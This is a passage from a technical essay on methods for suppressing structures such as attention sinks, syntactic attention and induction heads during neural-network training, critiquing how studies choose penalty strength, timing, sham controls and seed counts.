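Wang concludes that attending to nothing explains almost all of the benefit in the smallest network, and that by 350 million weights filtering contributes about as much as attending to nothing. The trend up to 124 million weights is fairly convincing, but the comparison at 350 million is not, because one of the three seeds accounts for most of the sink logit's average improvement (the individual improvements were 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026).

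The value gate doesn't isolate filtering perfectly either. Suppose a head gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2 of its attention, and their gates are 0.1 and 1. The gated weights are 0.08 and 0.2, which has the same effect as shifting the head's attention to 0.29 and 0.71 and then shrinking its whole output to 28%. Wang counts this shrinking as filtering, although it also resembles attending to nothing. The gate used by Qiu and colleagues depends on the current token. Wang didn't train a gate like that, so the split may not apply to Qiu and colleagues' results.

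Two other findings suggest that weakening or strengthening the sink has little effect on the loss. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a gate like Qiu and colleagues' cut the sink ratio, a standard measure of how many heads depend on the first token, from 46.0% to 4.5%, while perplexity only went from 10.1 to 10.0. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes an attention mask that strengthens the sink, and reports that its methods reach a training loss comparable to gated attention's.

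Losing the sink may matter more for long texts. After Qiu and colleagues adapted their networks to read texts longer than those in training, the gated network scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark at 128,000 tokens, while the ungated one scored 31.7. Before the adaptation, the two scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a sink learned at one length adapts poorly to another, but they didn't test a gate that keeps the sink, so the gate could be helping in some other way.

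### The pattern goes but the function stays

With a sink logit, attention leaves the first token, but most of it goes to an imaginary token rather than to the rest of the text. In Wang's networks, the imaginary token received 31% of all attention at 124 million weights and just over half at 350 million. The heads could still do nothing, and often did. These experiments show that a network doesn't need a first-token sink if it has another way to do nothing, but not how it would develop if it had no way to do so.

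In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, gates computed from the current vector almost eliminated the sink, while gates with a fixed setting left the sink ratio above 40%. A network evidently uses the sink to adjust how much each head contributes for each token, which a fixed gate can't do.

Blocking one way of building a structure is much less reliable than making the structure unnecessary. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's effect on position information, and the structure of the key weights. But architectures that leave out any one of these parts still develop sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that replacing every MLP with more attention layers raised the sink ratio to 73.9%.

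Under this kind of constraint, as when query and key weights are frozen, the network forms the pattern in another way. The argument about one-layer models is more reliable because it depends on what information a head can receive rather than on how a particular network uses its parts.

### Constraints that apply only during training

An architectural constraint can also apply only during training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) added gates that let only the *k* highest-scoring neurons or attention units in each group stay active for a given input. They trained the gates along with the network, then removed them, leaving a standard transformer.

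Choosing the top *k* is an all-or-nothing decision, so it gives no useful gradient. In the forward pass, the gates therefore switch units fully on or off, but in the backward pass the software pretends that they had used smooth weights:

w_i = exp(x_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(x_j ÷ T), where T = x_k − x_(k+1)

Here x_i is the score of unit *i*, and T is the gap between the lowest score among the units that stay on and the highest among those switched off. The published formula also subtracts a threshold from every score, but this cancels out. With scores of 3, 2 and 1 and *k* = 2, the forward pass uses weights of 1, 1 and 0, while the gradients are computed with weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The switched-off unit still gets a small gradient, so it can be switched on later.

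Ferrao and colleagues ran the network with and without the gates at each training step and added the two losses. Their method is therefore closer to a penalty than a prohibition, because the ungated loss still rewards solutions that use many units at once.

The experiment used small transformers, with 3.6 million weights including the gates, trained on simple children's stories. An automatic method searched each network for the connections that network used to work out who receives an object in a sentence. It found 79 in the ordinary network and between 30 and 70 in the eight self-ablated ones. Perplexity was 13% to 22% higher in the self-ablated networks, at 6.47 to 6.97 compared with 5.73 in the ordinary one.

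Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the constraint makes a network's computations more localised. This is plausible, but tightening the constraint didn't consistently reduce the number of connections. With separate selection in each layer, the counts for *k* = 8, 4, 2 and 1 were 36, 30, 54 and 36. The search also keeps only connections whose effect passes a fixed threshold, so a network that performs worse on the task might appear to have a simpler circuit.

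This design is useful for suppression experiments because the final networks all have the same architecture, so any differences between them must come from what they learned. A one-layer and a two-layer model, by comparison, also differ in what they can compute. But the constraint acts on every unit rather than on a chosen structure, and nobody has yet used it to suppress something as specific as an induction head.

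### What else changes with the architecture

Changing the architecture often changes the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues' full gate added 201 million weights, but adding the same number through extra attention heads gave only 28% of the improvement. A version with one gate value per head added 1.6 million weights and gave 88% of it, so capacity explains little of the result.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shrank each head's vectors from 128 numbers to 8, which cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.1% but raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3. With 16 times as many heads, which restored the total size, the sink ratio was 11.0% and perplexity was 10.7. About half of the rise in perplexity therefore came from lost capacity. The gate removed the sink without raising perplexity, so the other half may come from what a small head can't compute rather than from losing the sink.

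Matching the number of weights doesn't make two architectures equally expressive. If a one-layer model is widened until it has as many weights as a two-layer model, its heads still can't take each other's output as input. If the widened model performs worse, the missing induction heads are only one possible reason.

Architectures can also differ in their best learning rate, so a fair comparison uses each one's own best rate. For Qiu and colleagues' deeper network, that rate was 0.004 both with and without the gate, and the gate improved perplexity by 0.13. At 0.008 the difference was 1.87, so testing only that rate would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of about 14.

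The learning rate also affects the structure. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, lowering the learning rate of ordinary networks to a quarter of its usual value cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 18.6%. If an architecture trains well only at a low rate, its weak sink might come from the rate rather than the design.

Learning speed causes a similar problem. Training an ordinary network on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised its sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%. An architecture that learns more slowly will therefore seem to suppress the sink if experimenters compare networks after the same number of steps. Gates may well change learning speed. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows that they also weaken the gradients that pass back to the value vectors of heavily attended tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists how gates change during training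 as an open question.

### Lifting the constraint

With most tools, an experimenter can stop the suppression partway through training and see whether the structure and the capability recover. An architectural constraint usually makes this impossible. For example, adding a second layer to a half-trained one-layer model would allow induction heads to form, but the new layer would start from random weights on top of a first layer trained without it. If the model then learned slowly, the cause might be this mismatch rather than the heads forming late.

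Some designs are easier to reverse. Fixing *s* at 1 in a model with smeared keys restores ordinary heads, and the self-ablation gates are designed to be removed. A sink logit can also be removed, because the formula becomes ordinary softmax when exp(*b*) reaches zero. But if it were removed all at once, a head that was giving 90% of its attention to the imaginary token would have to redistribute it among the real ones, making the head's output ten times larger. Lowering *b* gradually would give the network time to adjust and let the experimenter watch whether a sink forms at the first token.

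## Choosing the strength and timing of suppression

With every tool, the experimenter has to decide how strongly to suppress the structure, when to start and when to stop. Choosing whether to remove a sink logit gradually or all at once is one example. Settings from earlier papers are a poor guide because the same coefficient can have very different effects in two networks, and the same training step can come before the structure forms in one run and after it forms in another.

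### A penalty coefficient is not a dose

The coefficient λ only sets the weight of the penalty relative to the prediction loss. Even with λ = 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used, the penalty adds 0.8 to a loss of about 2 if a text has 400 grammatical links that all reach the maximum score of 2. If the code averaged the link scores instead of summing them, the same effect would require λ = 0.4.

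Aoyama and Wilcox also used λ = 0.001, but in their GPT-2 models attention runs only from later words to earlier ones, so a head can give a link a score of at most 1. Their models also had 16 heads instead of 144. The same coefficient may therefore have produced different strengths of suppression in the two experiments.

The penalty on class-selective neurons has the same problem. Leavitt and Morcos found that strengths beyond about −5 badly damaged their networks, while Ranadive and colleagues used strengths as far as −20 with little harm, as long as they started the penalty late enough. Ranadive and colleagues also left the last part of the network, where selectivity is most useful, unpenalised.

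Doubling the penalty coefficient λ does not necessarily double the suppression. Once the penalty supplies nearly all of a weight's gradient, AdamW cancels most of the effect of a larger λ.

An experimenter should therefore report the suppression achieved as well as the setting:

suppression achieved = 1 − (suppressed score − untrained score) ÷ (ordinary score − untrained score)

If UAS is 0.10 in an untrained network, 0.60 in one trained normally and 0.20 in a suppressed one, the penalty has removed 80% of the gain that training would normally produce. The normal and suppressed scores should come from the same training step. Before the structure forms, the normal network's gain over the untrained one is close to zero, so the percentage means little.

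A single measurement at the end of training can also miss temporary structure, such as the brief rise in UAS under Aoyama and Wilcox's weaker penalty. Comparing the areas under the two UAS curves, after subtracting the untrained score from both, would include that rise.

### Plotting the response

The best way to choose a strength is to try several and plot the outcome against the suppression each one achieves. In this invented example, the untrained network again has a UAS of 0.10.

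| λ | UAS | Suppression achieved | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 0.0003 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.74 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 0.003 | 0.11 | 98% | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.54 |

Accuracy hardly changes until the penalty has removed more than half of the structure, which suggests a threshold. In the last row, suppression rises by only two percentage points, yet accuracy falls by 0.08, four times as much as in the step before, so the extra harm probably comes from some other effect of the penalty. Someone who had run only λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 would have attributed the whole drop of 0.21 to the loss of SAS.

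Comparing results across values of λ, averaged over seeds, gives better evidence about the effect of suppression than comparing seeds trained at the same λ. Those seeds will reach different levels of suppression, but the experimenter chose only λ, and a seed with weaker suppression may differ in other ways that affect grammar.

Aoyama and Wilcox tested two strengths of each penalty. On Natural Stories, a collection of reading times, the ordinary model's fit to human readers declined after its specialised heads formed. The fit levelled off with the weaker SAS penalty and kept improving with the stronger one. That ordering supports their explanation, but the copying penalty did not produce the same pattern. With the weaker copying penalty, the final fit on Natural Stories was worse than the ordinary model's, and on MECO, another collection, it was worse with both strengths. Two strengths are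 too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual response, or to show whether a reversal like this is real.

### Removing the same amount of repetition in two ways

For a data filter, the share of tokens removed is no better a measure of dose. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) separated two properties of repetitive text. Frequency, *F*, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability, *R*, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

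They generated artificial text from the statistics of English word pairs, trained 60 small networks on different combinations of *F* and *R*, and fitted a curve to the highest prefix-matching score in each network:

highest score = sigmoid(4.3 × [0.472 ln F + 1.251 ln R + 2.322])

With *F* = 0.1 and *R* = 0.5, repeated pairs make up 5% of the text and the curve gives a score of 0.83. Halving either *F* or *R* would remove half of those pairs, but halving *F* lowers the predicted score to 0.54, while halving *R* lowers it to 0.10. Copying is much more likely to be correct in the text with half the *F* than in the text with half the *R*.

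The exact values probably won't carry over to ordinary training, because these networks read only 64 tokens at a time and the researchers controlled repetition only in the second half of each text. It still seems wise to report *F* and *R* for filtered data, along with the suppression achieved.

### Releasing the penalty on SAS

To find out when SAS matters, Chen and colleagues trained networks with λ = 0.001 up to a chosen step and then set λ to zero. They tried several choices of that step, with three seeds each.

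Releasing the penalty at step 3,000 gave the best result. At 100,000 steps, networks trained this way had a loss of 1.75, compared with 1.77 for ordinary networks, so they assigned about 2% more probability to the correct word. By 300,000 steps both had a loss of 1.55, and their GLUE and BLiMP scores did not differ significantly.

The early advantage may be smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues chose step 3,000 for the release because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, then compared that loss with the ordinary network's. The best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. They mark the difference as significant, but their test doesn't correct for this selection. Training new seeds with the release fixed at step 3,000 would show whether the advantage holds.

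The intervention was also very brief. The learning rate rose steadily from zero over the first 10,000 steps, so it was only 30% of its maximum at step 3,000. Together, the penalised updates were equivalent to about 450 updates at the full rate.

Briefly suppressing SAS made it form sooner and more sharply once the penalty was removed. When the penalty was removed later, UAS rose later and by less, and after long enough suppression it did not rise at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network can go through either the breakthrough in SAS or the breakthrough in the alternative strategy, but cannot go through the SAS breakthrough after the other one.

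Networks released at around step 6,000, just as the alternative strategy was emerging, had worse prediction loss, GLUE scores and BLiMP scores than networks released well before or after. Their accuracy was the lowest in every BLiMP grammar category except ellipsis (sentences that leave out repeated words). Chen and colleagues infer that changing the loss during a breakthrough is especially harmful.

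Lack of recovery time can't explain this dip, because networks released later had even less time to recover and did better. But step 6,000 also falls while the learning rate is still rising, so it might be a bad time for any change. Varying the batch size would probably change when the alternative strategy begins, so an experimenter could test whether the worst release step moves with it.

### Equal training or equal recovery

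By step 100,000, a network released at step 3,000 has trained for 97,000 steps without the penalty, while one released at, say, step 50,000 has trained for only 50,000. Late release could therefore look harmful just because the network has had less time to catch up. To check this, Chen and colleagues also measured every network 50,000 steps after its release.

This check has the opposite bias. The network released at step 3,000 has 53,000 steps of total training, and the one released at step 50,000 has 100,000. No comparison can equalise both total training and recovery time, because total training is the suppressed period plus the recovery period. However, the overall pattern was the same in both comparisons, so neither imbalance is likely to have produced it. The check is useful and needs no further training if the right checkpoints exist.

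### Was it a critical period?

A critical period is a stretch of training in which a disturbance does damage that later training can't repair. In a sensitive period, the network is unusually vulnerable but can recover.

Earlier work studied this idea in image networks. According to Ranadive and colleagues, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille et al., 2018) found that when training data was corrupted early on, final performance never recovered. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar et al., 2019) studied regularisation, which covers techniques such as weight decay that limit how closely a network fits its training data. It found that removing some forms of regularisation after the early phase of training, or adding them only after that phase, had little effect.

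Chen and colleagues make three statements about their own results that don't fit together:

- Their introduction suggests that the alternative strategy's onset ends a critical period, because suppression beyond that point blocks SAS in the long term.
- Their discussion of related work denies that these are critical periods, because the network learns the suppressed behaviour as soon as it is allowed to.
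- An appendix reports that the critical period they observed does not persist in longer training.

The first two statements seem to describe different runs. A network suppressed briefly learns SAS readily after release, but one suppressed for longer does not. The third statement concerns the small benefit of release at step 3,000, which disappeared by 300,000 steps. We can infer little from that disappearance about whether late release does permanent damage.

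Only the results for long suppression could establish a critical period. But the table for 300,000 steps includes only the networks released at step 3,000 and those whose penalty never changed, so it can't show whether a network released at step 50,000, for example, would eventually have developed SAS. It is therefore safer to say that long suppression blocked SAS for as long as the networks were measured than to say it blocked SAS permanently.

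Chen and colleagues also compared the probabilities that networks gave to possible words. Despite the equal scores, networks released at step 3,000 still differed more from ordinary networks late in training than ordinary networks with different seeds did from each other. Their internal representations, however, were about as similar to those of ordinary networks as two ordinary networks' representations are to each other. An early intervention can thus have a lasting effect on a network's predictions without making it better or worse overall.

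### The first epoch of an image network

Ranadive and colleagues give clearer evidence of a sensitive period. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (full passes through the training images). In the early and middle parts of the network, class selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell over the next few. Removing the most selective neurons also did more damage in the early epochs than later.

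They then penalised selectivity in those parts of the network with α = −20, using five seeds for the two main comparisons. Together with an ordinary network, their runs cover every combination of early and late suppression:

| Early epochs | Later epochs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No penalty | Ordinary accuracy |
| Penalty | Penalty | Much lower accuracy, with no full recovery |
| No penalty | Penalty | Almost ordinary accuracy |
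| Penalty | No penalty | Slow recovery, over more than 20 epochs |

Comparing all four rows shows that early and continued suppression do more damage together than we would expect from either one alone. A penalty that starts after epoch 5 does little harm even though it stays on for 85 epochs, so an established network can tolerate it. The same penalty prevents recovery if the network has been suppressed from the start.

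Starting the penalty after one, two, three or four epochs was also nearly harmless, which places the sensitive period within the first epoch. An epoch of ImageNet takes about 5,000 updates at 256 images per update, so starting the penalty at several points within the first epoch would estimate the period's timing more precisely.

The effect of timing also depended on the penalty's strength. At α = −1, the start time hardly mattered, so an experiment that used only that value would have found no sensitive period. At −5, an early start was worse than a late one, and at −10 and −20 it was much worse.

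Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network behaves almost like a linear one early in training, so its later layers can directly use class-selective features in its early layers. They found that representations in early and late layers were much more alike at that stage. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the later layers used the selective neurons.

There is also a less specific explanation. Golatkar and colleagues found that ordinary regularisation matters mostly early in training, and the same might be true of a selectivity penalty, whatever selectivity contributes. Two of Ranadive and colleagues' results make this more plausible. *Promoting* selectivity early on did not help either, and they conclude that promoting and suppressing it are both harmful. Both also made the networks predict too narrow a range of classes for the first few epochs. The evidence for an early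 sensitive period is good, but it is less clear that the network is sensitive to the loss of selectivity in particular.

The slow recovery after early suppression may partly reflect the learning rate. A common schedule for 90-epoch ImageNet training cuts the rate tenfold at epoch 30, which usually brings a jump in accuracy. If Ranadive and colleagues used this schedule, the jump would have come at about the time their networks caught up.

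### Timing in language models

Aoyama and Wilcox compared penalties that stayed on during language model training, so their main results bear more on strength than on timing. However, on the Dundee collection of reading times, the direction of the effect depended on when they measured it. Models with suppressed SAS fitted human readers worse than the ordinary model around the time the ordinary model's heads formed, but better by the end of training.

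Chen, Luo and Pan deleted repetitive documents from only a limited window of training, so theirs was in effect a release experiment. The induction heads eventually recovered, which counts against a strict critical period, at least when the suppression is brief and partial.

### Predicting when induction heads form

A window such as "the first 3,000 steps" makes sense only in relation to the structure's onset, which moves with the training setup. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

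updates before onset ≈ 574,000 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of texts per update and C is the number of tokens per text. The formula was fitted to 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion weights. Each onset was dated by approximating the curve of the prefix-matching score with three straight lines and taking the point where the first two met.

For six of their settings, they trained three seeds each. Every run lasted 1 billion tokens. The table compares the formula's predictions with the average observed onsets. The observed values in the paper must be base-10 logarithms, so they are converted here.

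| Texts per update | Tokens per text | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million | 2% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million | 3% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million | 5% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million | 9% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million | 13% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million | 43% |

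When each update contains more text, the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. An experimenter therefore can't copy a suppression window from another setup by matching updates, tokens or the share of training completed. Suppression during the first 10% of training would cover the onset in the first four settings but miss it in the last two.

The formula is useful but less precise than its main reported result suggests. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets measured in tokens. But they convert updates into tokens by multiplying both the prediction and the observation by the same number, B × C, which inflates the correlation because it varies enormously between settings. In a tougher test, predicting the onset in updates for models left out of the fitting, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. Its predictions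 in the table range from 37% too low to 34% too high.

Seeds matter less. Within a setting, the standard deviation between seeds was between about 2% and 16% of the onset.

Model size had no significant effect on the onset, so a small pilot model could be used to estimate the onset in a large one. The evidence is more limited above 350 million weights, where all the models come from the Pythia family and share one batch size and text length. Aoyama and colleagues also trained all their own models with the same peak learning rate, so their formula can't be used to predict how the onset changes with the learning rate.

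Training on texts with more repeated word pairs made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply, but Aoyama and colleagues found no significant change in the onset. However, the correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64, and they tested only a few levels of repetition, so more repetition might well make the onset slightly earlier.

The formula covers only induction heads. For the batch size and text length that Chen and colleagues used with BERT, it gives an onset of about 1,500 updates, whereas SAS began to form at around 20,000. Aoyama and Wilcox found that batch size affects the onset of SAS in GPT-2 models, but Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a similar formula applies to SAS.

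### Placing the window

Given errors of up to a third or so, the formula is better for deciding when to save checkpoints than for setting the window itself. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Save frequent checkpoints from half the predicted onset to twice the predicted onset. For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, that means from about 1,400 to 5,600 updates.
2. Train an ordinary network with each seed and date its onset.
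3. Train at least one network with suppression on throughout, and look for breakthroughs that appear only in that run.
4. Set the windows for each seed relative to its own onset.

The third step matters because the alternative strategy's onset was visible only in the suppressed network. In BERT, releasing suppression at that onset, step 6,000, did the most harm, and ordinary runs alone would have given no reason to avoid it.

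The suppression windows should be equally long, so that timing does not vary with duration. If the structure's onset is at 3,200 updates, the experimenter might suppress it from 0 to 1,600, from 2,400 to 4,000, or from 6,400 to 8,000. The amount of suppression will still differ between windows, because there is hardly any structure to suppress before the onset. Harm from the first window would mean either that the network needs some early precursor of the structure or that the tool itself is harmful.

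Using batch size to delay a structure can also change the final loss, so the delay shouldn't be treated as the only effect. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs with 1,024-token texts, induction heads formed earlier with each increase in batch size, but the final loss improved only up to 64 texts per update and then got worse.

### What else changes at release

Removing the penalty suddenly can disturb a network whose weights have adjusted to it. If the prediction loss pushes a weight up and the penalty pushes it down equally hard, the weight stays still until the penalty is removed, and then the full push from the prediction loss moves it. Some of the change after release may therefore come from the sudden removal rather than from the structure returning. Lowering λ over about a thousand steps would make the transition less abrupt. Sudden changes aren't always harmful, though, since Ranadive and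 colleagues switched on a very strong penalty after epoch 5 with little effect.

The experimenter should also compare networks by prediction loss alone, because removing the penalty at release itself lowers the total loss.

AdamW's running average of squared gradients still reflects the penalty after release. Under the usual settings, an old gradient's contribution halves about every 690 steps. If the penalty had raised the average to ten times its normal value, the weight's updates would start at about 32% of their normal size after release, reaching 48% after 1,000 steps and 83% after 3,000. These smaller updates can make a structure appear late for reasons unrelated to a critical period. Weights that had no gradient during suppression show the opposite effect, with updates that are too large at first. If the experimenter resets AdamW's averages at release, the comparison network needs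 the same reset at the same step.

The learning rate can make recovery periods unequal even when they contain the same number of steps. Many schedules lower the rate along a cosine curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again until it reaches zero. If one network can recover from the 10% mark to the 60% mark of such a run, and another from the 50% mark to the end, the learning rates in the first period add up to about 70% of the whole run's total, compared with only 18% in the second. The second network might fail to build the structure just because its weights can no longer move far enough.

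Chen and colleagues' check at 50,000 steps after release mostly avoids this problem. Their learning rate rose at first, then fell linearly. If it was due to reach zero at the planned millionth step, 50,000 steps of recovery were equivalent to about 46,600 steps at the full rate after a release at step 3,000, and about 46,700 after a release at step 50,000. In shorter runs, the experimenter could hold the learning rate constant until the last network has recovered, or measure each network when its learning rates since release add up to the same total.

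## Controls for off-target effects

Suppose an experimenter applies a penalty with a sensible strength and window, UAS collapses, and grammar accuracy falls. The loss of SAS would explain the lower accuracy, but the penalty might instead have caused it by disturbing training in general, slowing it down or doing lasting damage. Each of these explanations predicts different results, so the experimenter can test it with an extra run or measurement.

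### General disturbance: a sham penalty

A penalty on attention can change how well a network predicts even if it has nothing to do with grammar. *Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* (NeurIPS 2025) describes a penalty on heads that spread their attention too evenly, regardless of which words they attend to. It lowered the perplexity of GPT-2-style models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is a fall of 0.22 in loss, about as much as SAS suppression raised BERT's loss. Some versions also let heads learn how sharply to focus, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025) reports a 7.8% improvement from a similar penalty in a GPT-2 variant with fewer non-linear functions.

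Suppressing SAS also changed the entropy of BERT's attention, so part of its effect may have come from that change. To find out, an experimenter needs a sham intervention, which applies the same kind and amount of disturbance to something other than the structure. Chen and colleagues did not train one. A suitable sham would penalise attention between words that have no grammatical link:

L_sham(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ × Σ_{(k, l) in S} γ(k, l)

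Here γ is the same attention score as in the SAS penalty, and S contains one random unlinked pair for each grammatical link in the text. The linked and unlinked pairs must have the same distances between words and the same average γ.

Sham pairs have to match the distance between grammatical neighbours, which tend to be close together. In a text of 512 tokens, two positions picked at random are 171 tokens apart on average, and only 0.4% of pairs are adjacent. A sham that used random pairs would hardly affect attention to nearby words. The suppressed network would then lose local attention as well as SAS, and comparing it with a sham network that kept both couldn't show which loss caused a difference between them.

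The unlinked pairs in the sham have to match the linked pairs in attention, because attention determines how much the penalty disturbs a head. The gradient λα(1 − α) is 0.21λ for a word that gets 0.70 of a head's attention but about 0.05λ for one that gets 0.05. Removing the smaller weight would also shift only 0.05 of the head's attention to other words. If the unlinked pairs get little attention, the sham will seem harmless because it barely changes the head.

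A text may not have enough suitable pairs. "The bird builds ugly nests" has three links between adjacent words but only one unlinked adjacent pair, *builds* and *ugly*. A sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 links and *n* − 1 adjacent pairs, so it has enough unlinked adjacent pairs only if at most half of its links join adjacent words. When a text has too few, the experimenter can give the available pairs extra weight or leave some links out of the real penalty.

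The whole procedure might look like this:

1. Train an ordinary network and record γ at each checkpoint for linked and unlinked pairs at every distance.
2. For each link in a training text, draw an unlinked pair at the same distance. Favour pairs with more attention until the average γ matches that of the links at the same stage of training.
3. Train the sham and suppressed networks with the same λ, starting weights and order of examples.
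4. Check that γ on the penalised pairs fell by about the same amount in both networks. If it didn't, adjust the sham's λ and train again.

The experimenter should also measure UAS in the sham network, because some of the attention taken from unlinked words will go to grammatical neighbours, which may strengthen SAS. A sham with stronger SAS would be a poor baseline, since promoting SAS raised BERT's loss even more than suppressing it did.

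The sham could also harm grammar directly. *Builds* and *ugly* are not linked to each other, but both are linked to *nests*, so attention between them might help the network parse the sentence. Penalising such pairs would make the effect of losing SAS look smaller than it is. The experimenter could exclude words that are two links apart, but the bird sentence would then have no adjacent pairs left.

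Comparing two real penalties is a less demanding substitute. In Aoyama and Wilcox's runs, the SAS penalty generally improved the final fit to human reading times, while the copying penalty gave mixed results. This suggests that not just any attention penalty would improve the fit. However, the copying penalty acted on repeated random tokens and the SAS penalty on ordinary text, so the disturbances probably differed in size as well as kind.

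An experimenter can also reproduce one side effect by itself. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) studies networks that do better on a task after a warm-up on abstract data. Three heads that carried the benefit had concentrated attention, with an average entropy of about 0.8. The experimenters used a penalty to give three heads the same entropy in a network without the warm-up. Across ten seeds, that network still did much worse than the one with the warm-up, so concentrated attention alone did not produce the benefit. A similar test for SAS would be to give an ordinary network the suppressed network's attention entropy and check whether its grammar got worse.

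### Chance: how many seeds?

After 100,000 steps, suppressing SAS had lowered BERT's BLiMP accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67. Suppose a sham network scored 0.71 (a hypothetical figure). If the effects simply add up, 0.03 of the drop would come from general disturbance and the remaining 0.04 from losing SAS. That 0.04 is the gap between the sham and suppressed networks, so the experiment needs enough seeds to detect it:

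seeds per condition ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true gap. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.04, the result is 24.5, or about 25 seeds per condition. Chen and colleagues used three seeds, with which the experiment would detect a gap of 0.04 only about one time in eight.

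The calculation depends heavily on σ, which we have to infer from the paper's standard errors. The scores in the table are labeled as averages over three seeds, but the table doesn't specify what variation the standard errors measure. Elsewhere in the paper, error bars show variation between seeds in one plot, between BLiMP tests in another, and between batches of text in a third.

If the errors in the table are standard errors across three seeds, we can multiply them by √3 to get the standard deviations. At 100,000 steps, the errors of 0.02 and 0.03 become about 0.035 and 0.052, so a standard deviation of 0.05 is reasonable and perhaps slightly high. At 300,000 steps, both errors are 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of 0.087 and would require 74 seeds per condition.

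If the errors were calculated across BLiMP's 67 tests, they don't measure variation between seeds. This reading seems less likely, because the promoted network's error of 0.01 would then imply that its scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.08 across tests of very different points of grammar.

The formula also assumes independent seeds, roughly normally distributed scores and equal variance in both conditions. Using the exact t-test instead of this approximation adds about one seed. A one-sided test, which Chen and colleagues used, would need about 20 seeds. Pairing each suppressed network with a sham network that has the same starting weights and order of examples would roughly halve the number of seeds needed, if scores within each pair had a correlation of 0.5. Adding more test sentences would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between networks.

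In a reinforcement learning example from *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), two algorithms' average scores differed by about 1.3 standard deviations. The difference was significant with ten seeds but not with five. The hypothetical effect of losing SAS is only 0.8 standard deviations, so it would be harder to detect.

Training 50 BERT networks would be expensive, but an experimenter could use smaller models. Aoyama and Wilcox needed about 70 hours on one graphics card to train each of their small GPT-2 models. At that rate, eight cards could train 50 networks in less than three weeks.

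### Direction: reversing the sign

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) identifies which heads in a trained network matter for a task. It gives each head a gate between 0 and 1 and adjusts the gates to improve performance. An irrelevant head's gate might end up open by accident, so the method fits the gates twice from the same starting values, once with a slight pull towards 1 and once with a slight pull towards 0. The gates of helpful heads stay open in both fits, those of harmful heads stay closed, and those of irrelevant heads follow the pull.

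The same logic applies to a training penalty. If promoting and suppressing a structure change an outcome in the same way, the change may come from adding any term at all. If they change it in opposite ways, the direction matters. We can separate the two parts:

shared effect = (suppressed + promoted) ÷ 2 − ordinary

directional effect = (suppressed − promoted) ÷ 2

Here are the results for Chen and colleagues' networks:

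| Measure | Steps | Shared effect | Directional effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 100,000 | +0.435 | −0.185 |
| Prediction loss | 300,000 | +0.415 | −0.205 |
| GLUE | 100,000 | −0.100 | +0.050 |
| GLUE | 300,000 | −0.060 | +0.050 |
| BLiMP | 100,000 | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| BLiMP | 300,000 | −0.055 | −0.075 |

BLiMP was the only benchmark on which suppression did more harm than promotion, and general disturbance can't easily explain that pattern. At 100,000 steps, the shared effect accounts for half of the fall in BLiMP accuracy, close to the share assumed for the sham above.

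The shared effect is only a rough substitute for a sham control. It assumes that suppression and promotion disturb training equally, and that accuracy changes in proportion to SAS. If ordinary BERT has the best amount of SAS, moving it in either direction would lower accuracy, and the formula would wrongly include some of that loss in its estimate of general disturbance.

Promoting a structure can have its own side effects. A neuron can become highly class-selective by staying silent for most images, so promoting selectivity might lower accuracy just by silencing neurons. Leavitt and Morcos found that most neurons were still active for at least 80% of images at α = 0.7, where accuracy had already dropped, so silent neurons don't explain the drop.

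### Permanent damage: release and rescue

Removing a penalty will not restore a capability if the penalty has permanently damaged the network. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty at step 3,000, their networks matched ordinary ones on BLiMP by 300,000 steps, so brief suppression did no permanent damage to their grammatical ability. When the penalty is removed too late for a network to develop SAS, any lasting harm could come from the missing structure or from damage the penalty caused.

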